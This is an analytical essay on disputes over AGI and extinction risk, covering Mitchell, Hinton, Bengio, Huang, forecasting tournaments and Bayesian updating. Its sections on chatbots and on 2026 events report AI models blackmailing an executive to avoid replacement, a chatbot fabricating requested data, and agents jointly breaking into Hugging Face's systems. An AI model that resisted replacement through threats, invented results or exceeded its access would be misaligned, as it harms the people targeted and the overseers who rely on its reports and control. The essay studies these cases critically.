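In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, another column for Science, Mitchell (2024) argued that companies and governments were making plans around a term with no settled meaning. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine that could "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics" within three to eight years. Greasing cars proved harder for machines than chess, and definitions of AGI became narrower as a result. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind limited it to "cognitive" tasks, and OpenAI to "most economically valuable work". In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Mitchell traced the term's popularity to computer scientists of the late 1990s and early 2000s who thought projects like Deep Blue had made their field too narrow.

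Researchers have come no closer to agreement since then. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argued in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that talk of AGI creates an "illusion of consensus" and makes it harder to choose good goals. Their co-authors included Margaret Mitchell, who had criticized Hinton in 2023. But in 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three other academics argued in *Nature* that AGI already exists. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards… we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent".

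Melanie Mitchell wrote that most cognitive scientists do not think intelligence can be measured on a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar objection to graphs of AI progress, that intelligence cannot grow exponentially if it cannot be ranked along a single line.

The dispute over the term AGI has less to do with danger than it might seem. If Chen and his coauthors are right, AGI arrived without a catastrophe, so its arrival is not the moment to fear. But nobody can say when AGI will arrive if Mitchell is right that it hasn't been defined clearly enough. Either way, a worried person can drop the term and ask whether a particular system can, for instance, break into computers or manipulate people.

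The other half of Mitchell's column concerned goals. Many AI researchers treat intelligence as skill at maximizing a reward, a score that training pushes upward. Engineers train today's systems this way. DeepMind trained its AlphaGo program to win at Go, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 to predict the next word. Mitchell thought this view of intelligence lay behind the fear that a machine would pursue its goal at any cost. She quoted Bengio's example of an AI that is asked to fix climate change and designs a virus that kills much of humanity, because the instructions did not make clear what counted as harm.

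In Mitchell's account, people who study minds instead see intelligence as a mixture of general and specialized abilities, most of them suited to the conditions in which a species evolved. They also think that a person's goals grow out of inborn needs and the surrounding culture, and that a more intelligent person is better at seeing what others intend and adjusting to it. She quoted Katja Grace, who runs the AI Impacts surveys, as saying that for almost any human goal the idea of taking over the universe along the way is "entirely laughable". The column did not mention Hinton here, but this is its best reply to his claim that a capable system would find more control useful for almost anything.

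Mitchell's argument works well against Bengio's example as he told it. A machine that understood people would know that they did not want the virus, however vague their instructions. But it would also have to care what they wanted. Con artists are dangerous because they understand their victims well. The argument gives reason to think the risk is lower only if machines acquire goals roughly as people do, or if understanding what people want reliably leads a machine to want it too.

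Bowen Xu, a doctoral student working on AGI at Temple University, translated the column into Chinese and wrote a reply. He agreed that the paperclip story did not apply to AGI, but for a different reason. He expected a general system to learn many goals from experience, and he expected those goals to conflict often, as ours do. He did not accept that the importance of bodies counted against AGI. Researchers want a concept of intelligence that covers people, animals, swarms and perhaps aliens, so they leave out biological detail on purpose.

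Mitchell also doubted that a machine could make itself vastly more intelligent by rewriting its own software, because people cannot easily re-engineer their own brains. The comparison is weak because engineers can already copy, edit and retrain a model, which nobody can do with a brain. A machine able to do the engineers' work could copy, edit and retrain models too.

### Chatbots that lie and threaten

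By 2025 there was evidence of bad behavior by AI models to explain. In *Why AI chatbots lie to us*, her last column for Science, Mitchell (2025) described a colleague who had asked the chatbot Claude to collect data from a website and received perfectly formatted data that Claude had made up. She also described an experiment by Anthropic, which makes Claude. The testers told various models to play "Alex", an AI that reads a fictional company's email and has the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. They also told the models to consider how Alex's situation affected its ability to keep pursuing that goal. The emails showed that the chief executive planned to replace Alex and was having an affair. In nearly all the tests, the models threatened the executive to avoid being replaced.

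Mitchell thought the models' behavior had two simpler explanations than fear of being shut down or determination to carry out their mission. The first was that models learn from huge amounts of human writing to continue in whatever role the user gives them, and science fiction is full of AI systems that attack people to protect themselves. The testers had also packed the emails with hints that blackmail was an option. The second was a later stage of training in which people rate a model's answers. People tend to prefer polite, encouraging answers that agree with them, so models learn to flatter and sometimes to invent results when they cannot do what the user asked.

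The column mentions neither Hinton nor Bengio, but it weakens one piece of evidence for their view. Hinton feared that systems would come up with dangerous subgoals on their own, whereas in this experiment the testers supplied the main goal and strongly hinted at blackmail. That is a reason to expect such behavior less often without those cues. But a model with real access to email could still send a real threat, and the recipient would be no safer if the model was playing a role. The role-playing explanation would lower the risk only if engineers could keep models out of such roles, and Mitchell wrote that there was still no effective way to prevent the behavior.

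Mitchell took the danger seriously. She expected more trouble from AI agents, which carry out tasks in the world on their own, and agreed with researchers who thought that nobody should build fully autonomous ones. She wrote that AI systems must always remain under human control and supervision. Her position on this was close to Bengio's, although they disagreed about what goes on inside these systems.

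In September 2025 Mitchell published "Magical Thinking on AI" in her newsletter, *AI: A Guide for Thinking Humans*. She was replying to the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman, who had warned of approaching superintelligence and called for the United States and China to regulate AI together. According to The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI*, Friedman relied heavily on his friend Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive. Mitchell objected to stories about AI "teaching itself" new languages and chatbots with hidden agendas. She said training data could explain these examples and others had already debunked them.

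Mitchell's essay criticized Friedman, who had repeated the warnings, and Hinton and Bengio are not responsible for his mistakes. It would be a reason to lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe only if Friedman's stories had been among the main reasons to expect one. Bengio's 2023 argument did not depend on any AI having taught itself a language. Mitchell did not oppose regulation, as long as it was based on facts and people stayed in charge of it.

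### The case against the evidence of 2026

Mitchell softened one of her positions in March 2026, when she told Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that she was "agnostic" about whether intelligence needs a body, though she thought a body made learning more efficient. This makes her argument about the fourth fallacy much weaker. She still believed that large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, lacked adequate "world models", meaning internal pictures of how things work that help a person deal with something new. She also said that some claims by the more famous people in the debate were "just wrong". When Riley asked whether she meant Hinton, she named nobody, but said that many people were describing AI systems as sentient, devious and scheming, and that politicians were making policy on that basis.

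Later results challenged her doubts about novelty. ARC-AGI-3 is a newer reasoning test from the organization behind ARC. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that when the test launched in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the best models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and on the standard setup the score was 70.3%. A gap of nearly 30 points between two ways of giving the same test is the kind of fragility Mitchell told researchers to look for. But even the lower score is a gain of about 70 points in eight months.

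Mathematics is a harder case for her. De Toffoli and Duede recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that in May 2026 AI disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics in September and released hundreds of other results in October. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. According to Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, the formal proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

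Mitchell could point out that she had put mathematics among the easier things for machines in 2021, and success at it does not show that a machine can fix a sink. But two of her usual explanations for high scores do not work here. The models cannot have memorized a proof that nobody had written. They also cannot have got the right answer for the wrong reason, because a proof consists of its reasoning, and Lean checks that reasoning. In her NeurIPS essay, Mitchell had quoted with approval scholars who warned against inferring expert-level mathematical reasoning from success on Olympiad problems. That caution was sensible at the time, but a year later AI was solving problems that experts had failed to solve.

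De Toffoli and Duede reply that a proof should give people insight, and that these proofs do not. Mathematicians have good reason to care about that, but the lack of insight does not make the systems less capable. People who worry about losing control of AI are unlikely to find it reassuring that machines now produce correct arguments nobody can follow.

Mitchell discussed AI's part in recent mathematical breakthroughs in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), a podcast released in August, before the largest breakthrough. She still called AI an "alien intelligence" that works by nonhuman means, and still held that researchers lack good ways to measure it. The proofs are compatible with both claims, but it has become hard to maintain the suspicion, reasonable in 2023, that impressive results mostly come from leaked questions and shortcuts.

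Also in August, the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had worked together to break into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In her 2025 column, Mitchell had noted that models had so far resorted to blackmail and resisted shutdown only in staged tests, and had warned that agents might show more kinds of misbehavior. The break-in confirmed that warning. She may still be right that words like "scheming" misdescribe the agents' psychology, but Hugging Face had to deal with the intrusion whether or not the agents understood what they were doing.

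## Whether eminence gives authority, and the renewed dispute of 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quoted Paul Christiano, OpenAI's former head of alignment, who also saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control very soon.

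Coxon's post had more than 110 million views within days. Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, and some people thought Hubinger's support was marketing. Coxon denied that the fear was a stunt. He wrote that senior people in the industry chose their words carefully for the press and were more frightened in private.

Hinton appeared on the BBC's Newsnight the day after the resignation. The Chinese news site Ifeng (2026), relaying a Business Insider story, reported that he thought 10% was not an unreasonable estimate of the risk, but that nobody knew how to make a sensible one. He also said it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%. If nobody knows how to estimate the risk, it isn't clear what rules out 1%. He may have meant that such a low figure implies more confidence in our safety than anyone can justify.

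Andrew Ng told Bloomberg TV on 17 September that the warnings were "much more science fiction than science". He said, much as he had in 2023, that the industry was stoking fear to win publicity and shape regulation. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, found that people had imitated Coxon's post but had not coordinated. Ng's charge fits Coxon badly in any case, since Coxon was attacking the companies he had worked for.

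Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, went further. He told CBS there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending in 2030 and questioned the motives of those who warned of it (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). Nvidia supplies the chips for much of the AI industry and has become the world's most valuable company, so a slowdown could cost it a great deal. But in August Huang had said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). He also told the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein that if laboratories could not contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down".

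### Hinton's 10 to 20 percent

Hinton has usually put the risk at 10% to 20%, but the event and the period have varied. Axios described his figure as the chance of human extinction, while Scribner's *Enough predictions* (2026) described it as the chance of "societal collapse", which people could survive. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), Hinton said in July 2025 that there was a 20% chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years. His estimates can be compared with other people's only if they concern the same event.

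Hinton said in a 2024 question session that the 10% to 20% figure he gave in public allowed for the opinions of people who were less worried, and that his own estimate was above 50%. In August 2026 he told CNN that estimates like his amounted to a "wild guess".

He defended the warning in the Guardian on 13 October, after Huang had attacked it. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reported him as saying that he was not predicting anything specific but pointing to a serious risk, and that people would not board a bus if they were told it had a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison explains why a 10% risk would be intolerable, but it gives no reason to think that the risk from AI is 10%, which cannot be estimated from past cases as the risk of a bus crash can.

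On the same day, Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in proposing a global body that would write rules for containing AI models with hacking abilities and keep a record of failures. That proposal doesn't depend on the 10% figure, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face had already shown that containment can fail.

### The argument about authority

Nobody in the dispute set out the case against Hinton's and Bengio's authority in full, but it comes to this:

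1. Building neural networks teaches people how such systems work and how to improve them.
2. Forecasting an AI catastrophe also requires judgments about criminals, governments, defenses and machines that nobody has built yet.
3. A person's judgment deserves extra weight only on the kinds of question where that person has shown skill or has had a fair chance to acquire it.
4. Nobody has had that chance with AI catastrophes, and the builders of neural networks have no good track record on similar questions.
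5. Eminence in building neural networks therefore gives no special authority in forecasting an AI catastrophe.

The conclusion concerns how much weight to give someone's word, and it is compatible with a high risk as well as a low one.

Huang made the argument outright on 23 September 2026, when Klein asked him about Hinton's estimate. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he said. He added that the track record of people who predict doom was "literally horrible".

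Kyunghyun Cho of New York University had made most of this argument in June 2023. His work on machine translation helped lead to the kind of network behind ChatGPT, and Bengio had supervised him. In VentureBeat's *Top AI researcher dismisses AI extinction fears, challenges hero scientist narrative*, Cho complained that organizers of open letters always put Hinton and Bengio at the top. He thought this encouraged a false picture of science, in which a lone hero emerges from the laboratory after 20 years with AGI, when in fact thousands of people had built the field together. He respected both men but said "they're all just individuals", and he considered any such forecast partly subjective. He also called his own authority "not well-calibrated".

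The three main skeptics mostly implied the argument against deferring to eminent researchers. Ng came closest to stating it in late 2023, when he told the Senate that he wanted something better than appeals to authority. Domingos was shocked that experts could overrate GPT-4 so badly, which suggests that he didn't trust their judgment. Mitchell asked for evidence but didn't say that people who build neural networks were poor forecasters. Bengio himself had accepted that expertise in AI was not enough by itself to estimate the risk.

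### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

Huang's main evidence was a forecast Hinton made in 2016. Hinton told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years neural networks would read medical scans better than radiologists could. He allowed that it might take ten.

Hospitals kept hiring radiologists. Lohr (2025) reported in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*, in the New York Times, that the radiology staff of the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had grown by 55% since 2016. According to OncoDaily's *Jensen Huang Delivers a Powerful, Hopeful Answer to Gloomy AI Job Forecasts*, Huang has said that the total number of radiologists also rose and that nearly all of them now use AI in some way. He explains this by distinguishing the task of reading scans from the purpose of the job, which is to diagnose and care for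 patients, and he argues that hospitals that read scans faster can treat more patients.

Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He was more candid in the June 2026 interview *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, where he called his forecast "a bad prediction" and gave two reasons. The first was that AI makes each scan cheaper to interpret, so doctors order more scans, and the extra work keeps radiologists employed. The second was that he had not known enough about what radiologists do. He had based his idea of the job on a former student who disliked dealing with people and had therefore taken a job in which he only read scans.

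He said he had been "way early" but still expected AI to read nearly all scans eventually. He gave no new date, so that part of the forecast is hard to test.

Hinton's radiology forecast supports the argument about authority better than an entirely wrong forecast would. He was largely right about the part he knew, that networks would become useful for reading scans, but wrong about the demand for health care and the daily work of doctors. Forecasts of catastrophe also depend on how institutions and people respond to a technology. He expected change too soon, and the same error would make a forecast of disaster too alarming.

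But one forecast is too little to judge Hinton's record by. Huang told Klein that "all" of Hinton's predictions had been wrong, which is false. Hinton bet his career on neural networks when most researchers expected them to fail, and they now underlie the industry that buys Huang's chips. Hinton also told the Guardian that rogue AI agents communicating among themselves had sounded like science fiction to people only a few years earlier, and had since come true. The Hugging Face break-in shows he was right about that, though it falls far short of AI taking over the world.

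### When expert intuition deserves trust

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about when to trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, while Klein had studied firefighters who made good decisions in seconds. But in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to have patterns to learn, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters do not. Kahneman and Klein warned that confidence is a poor guide, because people can feel equally sure whether or not the conditions are met.

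Training neural networks meets the conditions fairly well. A researcher changes something, sees within hours or days whether the network's error has fallen, and after some decades has a good sense of what tends to work. Nobody can practice predicting human extinction this way, because it has never happened and nobody could learn from it afterward. Kahneman and Klein also observed that professionals may have real skill at some parts of their work and little at others, often without noticing where the skill ends. Hinton's radiology forecast looks like an example.

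Kahneman nevertheless joined Hinton and Bengio, as Lovely notes, in signing the October 2023 position paper that warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. This is consistent with the two conditions, because they apply to intuition, meaning judgments whose grounds the expert may be unable to explain. Anyone can examine a written argument step by step, whether or not its author has good intuitions.

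If experts on AI lack the right kind of practice, experienced forecasters might do better. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in a 2022 tournament with 80 experts on various threats to humanity and 89 "superforecasters", people who had done exceptionally well at predicting world events in earlier contests. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap.

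Both figures are well below Hinton's, and the people with the best forecasting records gave the lower one. This is probably the best evidence that the builders' alarm is excessive. But the forecasters gave their answers before ChatGPT came out, and they had earned their reputations on questions whose answers became known fairly quickly, such as who would win the next year's elections, so their records are a weak guide to how well they can forecast the year 2100.

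The Institute later checked the questions that had come due by 2025. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. On three tests of AI systems and one mathematics competition, the experts had given the progress that occurred an average chance of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%. For example, the experts had given AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025.

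The experts predicted AI progress somewhat better than the superforecasters did, but both groups underestimated it, the opposite of Hinton's mistake in 2016. Across short-term questions on all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. These results weaken the case for simply preferring the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate, but they don't show who is right about extinction, since someone can underestimate what machines will do and still be right that people will keep them under control.

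### Reasons in place of rank

The argument about authority applies equally to confident skeptics. Ng, Domingos and Huang have had no more practice with AI catastrophes than Hinton has. If a distinguished career cannot support an estimate of 10%, it cannot support "0%" or 1 in 10 million either. Huang demanded science from Hinton, then offered a more precise forecast than Hinton's with no calculation behind it. But he limited it to 2030, which makes it more plausible than a forecast of zero for the whole century.

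Technical knowledge is relevant to parts of the forecast, such as whether a method will scale up or whether anyone knows how to give a machine reliable goals. People inside the companies have such knowledge too. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for controlling a superintelligence deserves considerable weight because it concerns his own field and employer. His estimate of extinction within a decade also depends on things he is in no special position to know.

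Bengio has relied mainly on reasons. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), he answered his critics' objections one at a time. To people who think AGI is decades away, he replied that nobody can be sure of this, and that safety research and new laws take years, so the work has to begin early. To people who expect a smarter machine to be kind, he replied that nobody knows how to ensure this. To the charge that fear of AI is a version of Pascal's wager, in which a huge enough loss justifies acting on even the tiniest probability, he replied that the probability here is not tiny.

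Readers can assess these replies without knowing that Bengio won a Turing Award. The first reply is strong because a long timeline helps only if people use the time. The reply about Pascal's wager depends on the disputed probability.

In 2025 Bengio told the Wall Street Journal that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. This is an effective argument against someone who accepts roughly that figure but isn't concerned, since people spend heavily to prevent much smaller and less likely disasters. It doesn't work against Ng, who thinks the risk is 100,000 times smaller. It also doesn't establish which precautions are worth taking, and a precaution may itself lead to deaths just by delaying useful medicines.

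Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, rejects the premise that intelligent machines will seek power. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the urge to dominate comes from evolution in social species, not from intelligence, so machines need not have it. This is a good reply to stories about ambitious robots, but Hinton argued that a machine would seek control as a means to its other goals, which requires no inherited urge. LeCun has also said that we should have some hint of how to design a machine smarter than a house cat before worrying urgently about controlling one smarter than ourselves. That comparison has become less convincing since machines began solving famous problems in mathematics, although LeCun was thinking largely of a cat's understanding of the physical world.

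Dissent also came from Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, three of whom worked at Mila, published *The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk* in July 2023. They argued that species usually drive others extinct by competing for the same resources, whereas AI depends on people to run its mines, power stations and factories, so a machine that killed us would soon stop working. The argument is strong as long as machines need human labor, but it is less reassuring about a machine that does not care whether it survives, or one that keeps people alive and takes control away from them.

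These critics know neural networks well, and several know Bengio well. Their disagreement suggests that concern about extinction doesn't simply come from experience building such systems.

### How much a warning should change a listener's mind

A calculation with invented numbers shows how an eminent researcher's warning could change a listener's estimate of the risk. Suppose the listener starts at 2%, which is odds of 1 to 49, and thinks the warning is twice as likely if the risk is real as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, the odds double to 2 to 49, which gives a probability of 2 ÷ (2 + 49), or about 3.9%.

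| What the listener has heard | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| One warning | 2 to 49 | 3.9% |
| Two independent warnings | 4 to 49 | 7.5% |
| Two warnings, the second wholly dependent on the first | 2 to 49 | 3.9% |
| Two independent warnings and one equally weighty dissent | 2 to 49 | 3.9% |

A second warning doubles the odds again only if the second researcher reached that view independently, and it adds nothing if it merely repeats the first. Hinton's and Bengio's warnings fall between these cases, since Bengio says they reached their conclusions separately, but their published arguments overlap. A dissent from someone like LeCun, if the listener gives it equal weight, halves the odds and so cancels one warning.

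In these terms, Huang is claiming that Hinton is equally likely to warn of the danger whether or not it is real, so his warning should not change the odds. That seems too strong, because Hinton knows a good deal about some of the steps involved. But if each warning should only about double the odds, the starting estimate matters far more than the warnings do. Two independent warnings would take a listener who started with Ng's 1 in 10 million to only 4 in 10 million, but would take one who started at 20% to 50%.
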